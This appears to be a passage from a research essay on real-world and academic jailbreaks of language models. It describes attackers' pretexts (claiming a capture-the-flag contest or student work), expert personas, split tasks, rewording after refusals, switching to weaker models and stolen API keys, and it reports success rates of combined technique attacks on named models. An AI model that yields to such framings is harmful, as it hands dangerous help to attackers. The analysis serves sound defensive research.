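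Computer Weekly reported that Google had seen only a "handful" of these attempts. In one, a state-backed group pasted public jailbreak prompts into Gemini and added simple instructions to encode a file's text and write it into a program. Gemini supplied Python code that converts one encoding to another, which is harmless on its own, but refused when the group asked for the same code in VBScript, a Windows scripting language. The group also tried public prompts to get code for a denial-of-service tool, which floods a website with traffic.

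Fortune (2025) reported that attempts to get around Gemini's guardrails were less common than using it for ordinary research on targets and vulnerabilities. Sandra Joyce, vice-president of Google Threat Intelligence, later wrote that the groups had used Gemini mostly to be more productive.

By November 2025, the examples had changed from copied prompts to pretexts. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes a group linked to China that asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system it had already broken into. Gemini declined to give details. The group then claimed to be playing in a capture-the-flag contest, where people practise hacking, and got useful answers. It then opened many prompts with the same story when asking about phishing, breaking into particular email services, and building web shells, which give a hacker remote control of a server.

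This is the clearest published case of a serious attacker reusing a pretext. The group found the pretext after a refusal, saw that it worked and kept using it. Google doesn't say how many prompts the group used it in or for how long, so the case shows that reuse happens but not how often.

An Iranian group known as TEMP.Zagros used several pretexts, claiming at times to be a student finishing a university project and at other times to be writing a paper or an international article on cybersecurity. Google Threat Intelligence Group says the activity triggered safety responses but doesn't say which pretexts worked, if any. The group harmed itself more by pasting in a script that contained its control server's address and an encryption key.

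The pattern continued into 2026. The February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reports that APT31, a Chinese group, claimed to be a security researcher trying out a new tool and told Gemini to act as a cybersecurity expert. The May edition reports that another group, UNC2814, gave Gemini the role of a senior security auditor and made up a story about examining a router. It says attackers "often" use such expert personas. In its table of techniques Google observed, the jailbreak entry lists only expert personas and the false stories that go with them.

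An expert persona is weaker evidence of a jailbreak attempt than a false story is. Many ordinary users ask a chatbot to answer as an expert because they hope for a better answer, and a hacker may do so for the same reason. Google has good grounds to call UNC2814's prompts jailbreak attempts, because the group lied about what it was doing. But an analyst who counted every expert persona in the logs as a jailbreak attempt would greatly overstate the size of the persona family.

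Some malware now carries its own prompts and sends them to a model while it runs. HONESTCUE, which Google found in September 2025, prompts Gemini to write a short program that downloads a file and runs it. Google Threat Intelligence Group notes that someone who didn't know about the malware probably wouldn't call the prompt malicious, so this is closer to a plain request than to a jailbreak. PROMPTSPY, which spies on Android phones, does use a jailbreak technique, giving the model a harmless persona to get past its safety filters. It then has the model locate the buttons on the victim's screen. Every copy of such a program can send the same text, so one author's prompt could appear in the logs thousands of times.

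At least one criminal group has tried to trigger refusals deliberately. Calcalist reported that UNC6780 pasted biological and nuclear weapon schematics into the comments of its malware so that AI security scanners would refuse to inspect the code. This isn't a jailbreak, since the group wanted the safeguard to work, but it shows that the group had thought about what makes a model refuse.

### Splitting, rewording and asking again

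Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse of Claude that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Apart from a chapter on rival AI companies, it contains 36 case studies on hacking, influence operations, surveillance, weapons, biology and fraud. Only about eight describe how someone worded or arranged their requests to get past the model.

The most informative case involves an Iranian who was building malware and phishing pages to use against other Iranians. Claude refused nine out of ten direct requests that were obviously malicious. The user also split projects into parts that each looked like ordinary web development and spread them across later, smaller sessions. Anthropic admits that its safeguards worked less well against this tactic.

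A group in northern Yemen used the same approach to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. It hid the software's purpose and divided the work so that no single session revealed it. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong.

Other users just changed a few words. A Russian-speaking propagandist in the Central African Republic had Claude score radio staff on their articles, partly by political loyalty. Claude flagged the political weighting, so the user gave it a neutral name and kept the scores. When Claude refused to name real people as militants, the user attributed the claims to anonymous sources. The operator of an election-manipulation platform in Malaysia also negotiated cleaner wording after refusals.

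In a Chinese surveillance case, Claude refused to produce a weekly report on potential troublemakers. The user tried again and got guidance that named ten private citizens to target for "control". Anthropic doesn't say whether the second prompt added a pretext, reworded the request or repeated it unchanged, and each would call for a different fix.

Outright lies about identity are less common in Anthropic's cases than in Google's. One user in China claimed to be an American defence manufacturer while writing specifications for an anti-torpedo system. A Chinese app studio used a subtler deception. It ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played thousands of characters that customers believed were human. The studio's instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary companion app, and Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange that Anthropic sampled. Claude sent about 2.36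 million messages in two weeks, so this studio would dominate a count by message, although it is only one attacker among the 36 cases.

Several groups wrote their own templates. A Chinese state security bureau turned its daily routine into a manual, with a prompt instructing Claude to act as an intelligence analyst serving the state. An operative working for officials in the United Arab Emirates loaded the same mission statement into hundreds of sessions. These groups reused their text heavily, but it was private and no forum collection would contain it. Most of it also isn't a trick. The Chinese bureau assigned Claude a role, but was open about who the work was for.

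### Trying many techniques, then repeating one

Anthropic's chapter on rival companies concerns distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Claude's hidden reasoning is especially valuable for this, and Anthropic has safeguards to keep it hidden. One AI company sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting the reasoning. Most failed, and the company then ran a larger campaign using the techniques that had worked.

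The Chinese technology company Alibaba's software added the same prompt to each request, which made Claude write out its reasoning before the answer. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba.

On their own, the 12,000 test requests suggest an extremely long tail of techniques, while Alibaba's traffic suggests a single template. These may well be two stages of the same process, in which someone tries many techniques and then repeats whatever works. The capture-the-flag group did this on a small scale when it got a refusal, found a story that worked and kept using it.

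These safeguards protect a company's product more than they protect the public, so it is debatable whether getting past them is jailbreaking. Alibaba's exchanges alone are nearly 18 times the 8.5 million conversations in all of Gray Swan's Arena challenges, so including them in almost any total would make it look as though one template accounts for everything.

### Actors who asked plainly

Many of the people in these reports may not have needed a jailbreak. Staff at three Iranian propaganda offices used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to reach Claude, which isn't available in Iran, then repeatedly told it where they were, which institution they worked for and what their jobs were. A political operator in Kenya asked for batches of exactly 50 tweets and openly told Claude to make them look spontaneous.

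Others asked for a tool instead of the harmful result. Claude refused to write profiles and propaganda for two Iranian surveillance units, but it helped with much of the software they used to identify people. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards, and Anthropic mentions no trick. In two biology cases, researchers worked on toxins and venoms with little interference from the safety classifier. Anthropic says this was by design, since the classifier is meant to keep novices from making known biological weapons.

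Google Threat Intelligence Group similarly wrote in May 2026 that attackers mostly use language models as everyone else does, for research and troubleshooting. A Chinese group called UNC795 used Gemini several days a week to fix code and do research. Gemini refused the group's requests to create anything that broke Google's policies, but the group evidently still found it useful for other work.

However, some cases may have involved a trick that the write-up leaves out. Anthropic's chapter on hacking has five main cases, including a Russian espionage operation against more than 20 organisations and an extortion gang that stole millions of payment card records. The chapter describes the attackers' malware and servers in detail but doesn't explain what any of them told Claude to get its help. At least one of them probably had to get round a refusal.

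One possible explanation is that the pretext was built into the software. Two of the five groups used public hacking frameworks such as PentAGI, which can direct a model through an attack with little human input. If a framework's standing instructions present the work as an authorised security test, everyone who downloads it gets the same pretext. Anthropic doesn't say whether that happened. It would be worth finding out, because Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) describes a general move this year from asking chatbots questions to having agents carry out attacks, where one set of instructions could cover thousands of requests.

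### Moving to a weaker model

Some people responded to refusals by sending the request to another model. Anthropic describes a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries covert access to American models. Its developers built a fallback that used a competitor's model for prompts Claude would refuse. They also wrote a test that failed if any of these prompts reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code because the developers presented the job as a fix for excessive refusals.

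A researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals stayed with Claude but ended up using its weakest models, Sonnet 4 and then Haiku 4.5, with no sign of a clever prompt. The classifiers on the stronger models would have blocked the work. Over several weeks, the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with the weaker models, which Anthropic thinks provided mostly clerical help.

The same thing happened with Claude Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model. Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities and gave up. Its employees switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's top model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

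Anthropic found no malicious hacking on Fable or on the more restricted Mythos models. This is modestly encouraging, because hackers had only a few weeks to use Fable during the period the report covers. Fable came out in June 2026, Anthropic suspended it for a while, and the period ended in August. Anthropic could also have missed some hacking. The Zhipu case is better evidence that the safeguards themselves drove people away, though it involves only one company.

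### Stolen and resold access

At least 14 of Anthropic's 36 cases involved getting round controls on who can use Claude, with methods including VPNs, resellers, rotating accounts and stolen API keys (codes that let a program use someone's paid account). Anthropic explains how someone got past the model's refusals in about eight cases.

One member of the extortion gang used a stolen key for about three weeks. A French-speaking activist ran a month-long hacking campaign entirely on stolen keys, switching between them so the traffic blended in with the owners'. Anthropic points out that a stolen key is worth money, provides free computing and makes the activity look like somebody else's.

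Claude will normally refuse a thief with a stolen key whatever it would refuse the key's owner, so the thief still needs a jailbreak for those requests. The stolen key does help the thief avoid slower safeguards, which rely on watching an account and banning it. Stolen keys therefore work well with split tasks, because if someone divides a project among five accounts belonging to five different companies, each company's logs contain only a fifth of it.

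Attackers might have much less need for a jailbreak if they could get an account with fewer safeguards. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, hoping to reach a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't released, but every attempt failed. Other groups have targeted suppliers, evaluators and trusted-access programmes to get at restricted models.

Google has seen the same trade. Google Threat Intelligence Group found Chinese groups using public software to pool Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts, and trying a script that registers premium accounts and immediately cancels them. In September, it reported that attackers were also stealing access to paid AI services (Mitchell, 2026, *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*). Bans do not keep people out for long when they have such a ready supply of accounts. Anthropic banned the operators of the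 virology platform in May 2026, and they were back within days.

### Underground services built on other companies' models

Criminals can also pay someone else to get around the safeguards. Sellers advertised a service called Xanthorox as a private, self-hosted AI for writing malware and phishing messages, but Google Threat Intelligence Group found that it ran on several commercial products, including Gemini, connected by open-source software. Google describes the underlying models as jailbroken but doesn't say how the sellers jailbroke them.

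A service like this could make attempts look very concentrated. If a thousand customers send different requests and the seller adds the same hidden text before each one, the developer receives a thousand uses of one template. The customers don't need to know what a jailbreak is. The service also gives the developer a single place to intervene. Google, for example, disabled every account and project it had linked to Xanthorox.

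The advertisements are poor evidence of which models criminals use. Group-IB lists prices for self-hosted models without restrictions, but the Xanthorox case shows that sellers may lie about self-hosting. Anthropic found another group that sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and stole their login details. Google thinks criminals struggle to build their own models and rely on mature commercial ones. If so, many users of underground services still face a commercial developer's safeguards, and their attempts to get around them should count as real-world jailbreak attempts.

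### The cases by method

Some cases appear in more than one row, and the table includes counts only where the reports support them.

| Method | Google, January 2025 to May 2026 | Anthropic, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | The most common kind of use; no count | Iranian propaganda offices, Kenyan tweets and possibly many more |
| Pretext or expert persona | Capture-the-flag group, TEMP.Zagros, APT31, UNC2814, PROMPTSPY | Anti-torpedo project, dating apps, virology platform |
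| Rewording or asking again | Capture-the-flag group | Central African Republic, Malaysia, Chinese surveillance report |
| Split task | HONESTCUE, if one harmless-looking part counts | Iranian malware builder, Yemeni missile group |
| Copied public template | A "handful" in January 2025 | None described |
| Novel technique | None described | None described outside distillation |
| Switch to another model | None described | Virology platform, bird flu researcher, Zhipu |
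| Stolen, resold or disguised access | Pooled accounts | At least 14 of 36 cases |

The row for copied templates may be the most surprising, because pasted prompts were common in public chat logs. Serious attackers tried them early on but seem to have been disappointed. Developers can also easily recognise famous prompts, so an attacker who relies on them may be refused and never do anything worth reporting.

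### Do serious attackers rely on a few families?

When Google and Anthropic explain how a hacker, spy or propagandist got past a refusal, the method is nearly always a false story, a persona, a change of wording or a task split into parts. These cases suggest, but do not establish, that serious attackers depend on a few technique families. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that attackers had not yet made a breakthrough in bypassing the core security of frontier models.

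Anthropic warns that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. This selection adds only a little support to the argument that jailbreak attempts reuse a few techniques. Finding old tricks in cases chosen for novelty could be stronger evidence than finding them in a random sample. But the novelty was mostly in what people did, such as building missiles or automating break-ins, and such cases can still begin with an old lie.

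The prompt logs that Cisco Talos recovered from attackers' own computers are better support because no developer's detector had selected them. False claims of permission were the usual technique in those logs too.

Undetected attackers are a bigger problem. If a detector catches familiar techniques more easily than new ones, as Qwen3Guard-8B did in tests, the familiar ones will look more common than they are. The opposite bias is also possible, because a strange string of characters may be easier to flag than a polite lie.

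Undetected attackers may also be using the same techniques more skillfully. Anthropic observes that openly malicious requests often indicate an unsophisticated user, and that more capable people hide their purpose in conversations that look beneficial. Someone who presents a convincing job title and a plausible research project is using a pretext, as the capture-the-flag group was. If most undetected cases are like that, a short list of technique families could include them even though a detector misses them.

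A harder problem is that the reports leave out so many techniques. About 28 of Anthropic's 36 cases don't explain how the person got past the model's objections, or whether there were any. Familiar techniques could account for anywhere from about 22% of the cases, if all 28 involved unfamiliar ones, to 100% of the jailbreaks, if none did. The omissions may not be random either, because a company can safely publish that someone pretended to be a student but has good reason to keep quiet about a technique that still works.

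The cases also come from only two developers, and many attackers use models from several. Anthropic investigated the Kenyan operation after OpenAI passed on a tip that someone it had dealt with before was active on its platform again. The dating-app studio used different companies' models for different tasks. An attacker who seems unimaginative in one company's records may have tried much stranger techniques on another company's model.

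Even a complete record would show only which techniques attackers chose, not which ones they are capable of using. Pretexts work well in cybersecurity because defenders and attackers ask many of the same questions. Google Threat Intelligence Group notes that the capture-the-flag prompts would have been harmless coming from a real player. Once a simple pretext works, attackers have little reason to look for anything better. If developers made these pretexts useless, for example by checking who their users are, the same people might turn to techniques they have never needed before.

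The evidence suggests that most of the serious attackers whom Google or Anthropic caught, and whose methods the companies chose to explain, used a few familiar techniques. It doesn't show what share of all serious attempts those techniques cover, or whether they will stay the same.

If developers published totals by technique family for the attackers they ban, they would need two extra categories, "none needed" and "withheld". Even a large "withheld" total would be useful, because readers would know how much data was missing.

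## Whether new attacks are recombinations of old parts

Researchers keep publishing new jailbreaks, while the criminals and state-backed groups that Google and Anthropic caught mostly relied on false stories, personas and tasks split into parts. These two facts may be compatible. If attackers combine a small number of techniques in a huge number of ways, their attempts could fit into a few technique families and still include many rare prompts.

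New attacks could plausibly be recombinations of old techniques, because even a short list of techniques allows many combinations. WildTeaming defined 35 techniques by hand and found about six in a typical prompt from the chat logs. There are more than 1.6 million ways to choose six techniques from 35, even ignoring order and wording. An analyst who counted combinations could therefore find that almost every attack was unique, even if all of them used only those 35 techniques.

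The hypothesis that new attacks recombine old parts is only interesting if it means that most new attacks use only old techniques. Any weaker version would count an attack that wraps an old story around a completely new encoding. Because the hypothesis describes a general tendency, it would take a steady supply of exceptions, not just one, to refute it.

### FAR.AI's building blocks

Timm and colleagues built their July 2026 test around combinations. They sorted their 67 techniques by the job each one does in an attack.

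| Kind of technique | Number | Job | How many per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core strategy | 23 | Carries the harmful request | One |
| Augmentation | 21 | Adds support, such as a persona or false authority | Any number |
| Transform | 17 | Changes the form of the content, for example by encoding it | None or one |
| Follow-up | 6 | Sends a fixed message after the model's first answer | None or one |

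The researchers devised a few of the 67 themselves. They usually rewrote the ones they had collected instead of copying the original prompts, because they expected companies to have patched any text that had circulated widely. In their view, what carries over to a new model is the mechanism. (Companies don't always patch the text, since FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* found an old public jailbreak still working on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.)

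If every combination were possible, the number of attacks would be

23 × 2²¹ × 18 × 7 ≈ 6.1 billion

where 2²¹ is the number of ways to include or leave out each augmentation, and the 18 and 7 allow for using no transform or no follow-up. Many of these combinations don't work together, and Timm and colleagues put the number of valid ones in the hundreds of millions. They allowed only one transform at a time because a model often can't make sense of text after several.

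A program assembled 1,000 attacks, choosing the augmentations, transform and follow-up at random. An experienced tester specified another 500 by hand. Running every attack on all 360 harmful requests would have been impractical, so each attack was first tried on eight requests per domain. Attacks that succeeded on at least half of these went on to 24 new requests, and those that succeeded on at least half of the new requests went on to the domain's full set of 72. The 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak applied to this full set.

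| Model | Universal, out of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, out of 500 handmade attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77.0%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The handmade pool was half the size of the random one, so the tester's advantage was greater in rates than in raw counts. A handmade attack was about 12 times as likely as a random one to be universal against Grok 4.5, and about 26 times as likely against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The true counts may be higher for both pools, because the automated graders missed about 24% of the successful answers in a sample that people also labelled.

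### A few additions did most of the work

Timm and colleagues spread both pools about evenly over the 23 core strategies, so the tester's advantage must have come from the other parts of the attacks. The tester reused a small set of these parts across core strategies and left out those that seemed likely to do badly.

The researchers used the random pool to check the tester's judgement. For each technique, they compared the success rate of random attacks that included it with the rate of those that didn't. The five techniques the tester favoured most all raised the success rate, while five that the tester never used made little difference or lowered it. So the tester's favourites were effective and not just one person's habits.

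The handmade attacks were split evenly, with about 22 for each core strategy, so the 385 that were universal against Grok 4.5 must have used at least 18 of the 23 core strategies. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the minimum is 11. Many different core strategies therefore worked once the tester had attached the right additions. This is the experiment's best support for the idea that a few parts can make a large number of attacks.

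It doesn't show how much a real attacker would concentrate on particular strategies. An attacker who could choose freely would probably find the core strategy that worked best and use it every time.

Timm and colleagues conclude that the tester exploited the same weak points as random search, but more effectively. They compared how often the two kinds of attack succeeded across ten pairs of model and domain for Grok and Gemini. The rank correlation was 0.93, where 1 would mean that the pairs came in exactly the same order for both. For example, neither pool of attacks produced a universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5.

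That correlation is limited evidence about techniques because it compares success rates, and a well-defended domain will resist most attacks whatever techniques they use. If Grok were easier to break than Gemini in every domain, and the order of the domains within each model were random, the expected correlation would still be about 0.76. Both pools also drew on the same 67 techniques, so the tester could not reveal a weakness that only a technique outside that set could exploit.

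The number of universal jailbreaks also exaggerates how many different ones there are. When Timm and colleagues estimate the cost of breaking a model, they discount attacks that share techniques. They define the overlap between two attacks as the number of techniques that both use divided by the number that either uses, ignoring any technique common to the whole pool. Two attacks with five techniques each, four of them shared, have an overlap of 4/6, or 0.67. For n equally weighted attacks with an average overlap of r, the effective number of different attacks is

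n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

so those two attacks count as 1.2. The 385 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 would count as only 3.3 if their average overlap were 0.3, a figure invented here for illustration. Someone who wants to know whether attackers have many ideas, or a few ideas in many arrangements, should look at the effective number.

None of the 1,000 random attacks was universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but up to about 0.3% of the whole pool could plausibly be, which is almost 300,000 attacks in a pool of 100 million. The tester's 500 attacks included none either, so combining these techniques by hand seems to be a poor way to break the two best-defended models. Timm and colleagues note that static attacks tend to plateau against such targets.

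The test is also limited because only one tester built the handmade attacks, and another might have done equally well with different favourite techniques. The researchers chose the 67 techniques in advance, so the results don't show how often attackers need one outside the collection. They do show that a few known techniques, well combined, were enough to break two leading models in July 2026.

### Rebuilding new attacks from old ones

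A more direct test would list the techniques in attacks published before a set date and measure how much of each later attack they account for. *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (Dabas, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) approaches the problem with dictionary learning, in which a program learns a limited list of elements and describes each item as a mixture of them. *RedDarwin* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes *Adversarial Déjà Vu* as breaking jailbreaks into reusable parts to characterise unseen attacks.

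If old parts describe new attacks well, that would support the hypothesis but wouldn't settle it. A long enough list of parts can describe anything, so the test should limit how many it uses for each attack. It should also try the same list on ordinary prompts. WildTeaming's procedure found techniques even in barely adversarial prompts, so a list that describes a new jailbreak might describe an ordinary prompt almost as well.

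Describing an attack is easier than inventing it. After seeing a new jailbreak, an analyst can describe it as an old persona combined with an old encoding, but might never have guessed that this combination would work.

Ma and colleagues had an AI agent build working attacks out of 47 published ones. Revising the old attacks one at a time improved 44 of them and raised their average success rate from 18.8% to 47.3%, so an attack that has stopped working may still contain something useful. When the agent combined two attacks, the success rate was on average 10.7 percentage points higher than that of the better one.

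The agent also devised some attacks without being assigned any old ones to start from. During development, the three best of these had an average success rate of 97%, compared with 98% for the three best combinations. The researchers then tried both groups on new requests and seven models, three of which the agent hadn't practised on. The combinations succeeded 85% of the time and the newly devised attacks 72%. Three of each is a small sample, but the gap suggests that combinations of old techniques may transfer better to new targets. The newly devised attacks weren't entirely new, since the agent could see the existing collection and reused parts of it.

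One result suggests that new attacks don't just recombine a few old parts. Ma and colleagues broke the 65 attacks they kept into small working parts and, after merging duplicates, had 364 different parts. If a few parts were combined in many ways, there should be fewer parts than attacks, but there were more than five times as many. Many parts appeared in several attacks, but the most reused parts didn't consistently appear in the strongest attacks. Timm and colleagues, by contrast, found a small set of techniques that reliably helped.

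Part of the disagreement comes from the level of detail. Ma and colleagues divided whole attack programs into very small parts, including the steps that control a search and choose which prompt to send. Some of these steps would never appear in a log of prompts. Sixty-five attacks are also too few to show whether the number of distinct parts would level off. A fair comparison would count how many new parts each additional attack adds, first among the early attacks and then among the later ones.

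The two studies also got different results for GPT-5.6 Sol, using different tests. Timm and colleagues looked for a universal jailbreak, meaning one fixed attack that works on at least 75% of a domain's requests, and found none. The agent in *RedDarwin* could choose a different attack for every request and change it after a refusal, and it got harmful answers to all 50 of its test requests within ten tries each. A model can apparently resist every fixed combination in a large test and still give harmful answers to an attacker who keeps recombining techniques.

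*Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (Burzyński, Rossi et al., 2026) offers evidence that attackers can arrive at similar techniques without copying each other. The researchers separately trained several small models to write jailbreaks for Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google. The successful prompts they inspected often cast the target as an expert or teacher and presented the request as coursework or research. The researchers note that these roles resemble the personas in jailbreaks people share online.

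In one training run, the prompts moved from openly hostile scenarios to academic ones. Google's threat reports describe a similar change among state-backed groups, from copied jailbreaks to claims of being a student or researcher. Perhaps both the groups and the trained models were exploiting how much a request for dangerous information can look like a legitimate one.

However, all of these attackers started from the same small model, and the main runs penalised them for moving too far from its original behaviour. Similarities between them may therefore come from that model. Burzyński and colleagues also based the comparison on reading examples and did not count how often each technique appeared.

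### New styles and automated search

Stylistic attacks may be an exception to the hypothesis that new attacks recombine old parts. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani et al., 2026) used a model to rewrite harmful requests in literary and scholarly styles. Across 31 models, the original requests succeeded 3.84% of the time and the rewritten ones between 37% and 65%, depending on the style. A filter trained on famous jailbreak personas, encodings and claims of authority might have nothing like these rewritten requests in its training data.

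Whether these rewrites count as new techniques depends on how finely someone sorts them. They disguise a request and place it inside a demanding task, and Giarrusso and colleagues' taxonomy already has families for disguise and overload. Galisai and colleagues trace the attacks to two weaknesses that researchers described in 2023. A model's training to be helpful can conflict with its training to be safe, and its safety training may not extend to unfamiliar kinds of text.

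Those two explanations are so broad that almost any jailbreak fits at least one of them. A more useful question is whether someone with an older list of techniques would have tried these styles. They might have, because disguise and fiction were both well known, but they couldn't have predicted from the list which styles would work. The most effective style succeeded almost 28 percentage points more often than the least effective. Success also depended on the target model. Anthropic's models complied with 16.7% of the rewritten requests, while several other companies' models complied with more than 65%.

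Automated search is a more serious problem for the hypothesis. The agent in *RedDarwin* often changed how the target would interpret the task and what kind of answer it had to produce, so an old idea could become part of a very different attack. Other programs search for any text that gets past a filter, whether or not a person would recognise a technique in it.

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* includes an automated attack called Boundary Point Jailbreaking. On 25 harmful biology prompts, it got past the safety classifiers on three Claude models between 92% and 100% of the time. Most of the other jailbreaks in the study rarely did, although many came from expert testers and some combined several techniques. An analyst could classify the attack as automated search, an old family, but a person combining techniques from a list of 67 would be unlikely to write the same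 text.

I therefore accept only a modest version of the hypothesis. New attacks seem to consist mostly of old techniques, and a few of these are enough to break weakly defended models. Against the strongest defences, attackers may need a search that adapts to the target, and the text it finds may not break down into familiar parts.

The same study suggests that as models improve, attackers may find it worth trying elaborate combinations that used to produce useless answers. Complicated jailbreaks have often made a model's answers worse, partly because a weaker model can fail to decode a disguised request. Jailbreaks that added more text generally reduced performance more, with a rank correlation of 0.69. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its benchmark performance when jailbroken, but the more capable Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when it had plenty of time to reason.

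### Why published attacks differ from those in use

Academic papers describe far more kinds of attack than the threat reports do, partly because researchers need something new to publish. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) argues that an attack paper often needs to show only one new failure, while a defence has to hold up against attackers who adapt to it. Each new model or interface also gives researchers another target.

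The number of papers fits that explanation. *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (Mia, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a different survey from the one that introduced PIAtlas, searched for work published since 2022 and found 271 candidate attack studies or methods and 88 for defences. Removing duplicates and out-of-scope work left 116 distinct attacks and 63 distinct defences, a cut of more than half for attacks and less than a third for defences. More repetition among the attack papers could explain some of that difference, but so could the removal of out-of-scope work.

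In the 2025 post *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, Rando complains that many papers take a known attack, change it slightly and report a success rate a few points higher. The most common examples are new fictional scenarios for role-play. Rando compares the field to ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark on which researchers competed for small gains in accuracy, and advises researchers to look for previously unknown vulnerabilities rather than propose yet another encoding.

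If Rando is right, much of the long tail of attacks in academic papers is variations on a few old techniques. The literature would then support the recombination hypothesis, even though the number of attacks in it seems to contradict that hypothesis. Small advances may still build knowledge and bring people into the field, as some of Rando's colleagues reply, but that doesn't make each variation a separate technique.

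The success rates that papers compete on are also a poor guide to which attacks matter. *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment* (2026) found only a weak relationship between an attack's success rate and how much it helped when researchers used it to improve a model's safety. The attacks that helped most individually didn't necessarily make the best set, perhaps because some of their benefits overlapped.

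Researchers have good reasons to prefer automated attacks. A program can try the same method on hundreds of requests, produce a success rate that other researchers can compare with their own, and run again when a new model comes out. A long conversation between a person and a chatbot is much harder to turn into a benchmark. Automated attacks can also be cheap. Burzyński and colleagues spent about $50 on each training run for a single harmful behaviour.

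Unlike researchers, criminals don't need a benchmark and can stop as soon as one attempt works. This difference existed before chatbots. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues looked for real attackers who used gradients, which are calculations showing how a small change to an input would affect a model's output, and couldn't identify any. Calculating gradients directly requires access to a model's internals, which the user of a hosted chatbot doesn't have. Newer automated attacks can work without that access, so the finding is weaker evidence about attackers today.

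Even a jailbreak that makes the news can be very simple. Willison, a software developer and blogger, cites security researcher Kate Moussouris on the jailbreak that led to Claude Fable 5's suspension. In her account, researchers asked the model to review some code for security problems, and it refused. They then asked it to fix the code and, in several manual steps, turned the results into scripts for testing the fixes. The jailbreak involved no cipher, persona or automated search, though it doesn't show what criminals do, because researchers carried it out.

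Professional testers fall in between. They supplied most of the collection in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, which relies heavily on ciphers. The attackers in Google's and Anthropic's threat reports seldom seem to have needed anything so elaborate, since a false story may be enough when a task also has legitimate uses. Someone who wants a model to explain a biological weapon faces stronger safeguards and has fewer believable excuses.

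Academic attacks and those used in practice are therefore more alike in their technique families than in their complexity. Both use personas, disguise and escalation, but academic attacks add programs that generate, score and revise the prompts. Users seldom seem to use such programs.

That could change if academic attacks become easier to run. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) turn the attacks in published jailbreak papers into working software so that researchers can compare them fairly. They acknowledge that this could also make misuse easier. *RedDarwin* packages its attacks so that a coding agent can select and adapt them. Some of the hackers Anthropic caught already used public frameworks that direct a model through an intrusion. If someone added a collection of jailbreaks to such a framework, its users could combine techniques from dozens of papers without reading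 them.

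## Whether blocking known techniques stops unknown ones

If most new attacks reuse old techniques, blocking the old techniques should also stop most of the new attacks, provided the filter detects the reuse. It may not, because two attacks that look related to an analyst may differ greatly in the features the filter checks.

### Evidence from inside the models

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) looked for relationships among 25 types of jailbreak by comparing what they do to a model's activations. They gave four open-weight chat models 352 harmful requests, with and without each jailbreak, and measured how the jailbreak changed the activations at the end of the request. The changes clustered by type. In two of the models, related types also lay near each other, with villainous personas in one area and fictional or poetic tasks in another.

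That seems to support the idea of separate families, but the next experiment complicated it. For each type that worked well, the researchers calculated a "jailbreak vector":

v = average of (activations with the jailbreak − activations without it)

They then took jailbreaks that had worked, subtracted one type's vector from the model's activations while it answered, and checked whether the jailbreaks still worked. Almost every vector stopped almost all the jailbreaks, including those of other types. If each type relied on its own mechanism, a persona vector should have stopped little besides personas. Depending on the vector and the model, between 0% and 14% of the jailbreaks still worked, compared with 57% to 71% after subtracting a random vector of the same size. Even the vector from GCG, whose strings make no sense to a person, stopped every jailbreak in the test on three models.

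Ball and colleagues suggest that many jailbreaks weaken the model's internal signal that a request is harmful. Most of the effective jailbreaks weakened it, but those that weakened it most didn't work most often. The experiment left out base64 and another simple cipher, as well as attacks over several turns, all of which may well work differently. The researchers subtracted the vectors only from successful jailbreaks, so the test doesn't show how often subtracting them would make a model refuse a harmless request.

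Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) reached a less hopeful conclusion in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and tested the resulting 10,800 attempts (presumably including the unmodified requests) on five small open-weight models. They then trained probes, simple detectors that read a model's activations, to predict from the prompt alone whether an attempt would succeed. Probes trained on examples of every method were right at least 70% of the time on all five models, and more than 80% on three.

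The researchers then trained new probes on the ten most successful methods, leaving out one method each time. On the omitted method, the probes often did no better than chance (50%). Their average accuracy was between 41% and 64% on four of the models, depending on the kind of probe. It was higher only on Ministral 8B (74% to 79%), which Kirch and colleagues note has had no explicit safety training.

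The scores below 50% may make the probes look worse than they are. If a method succeeds on only a third of requests, a probe that predicts success every time will score 33%, even if it assigns higher probabilities to the attempts that succeed. A defender could correct this by moving the cut-off, but only after seeing some examples of the new method.

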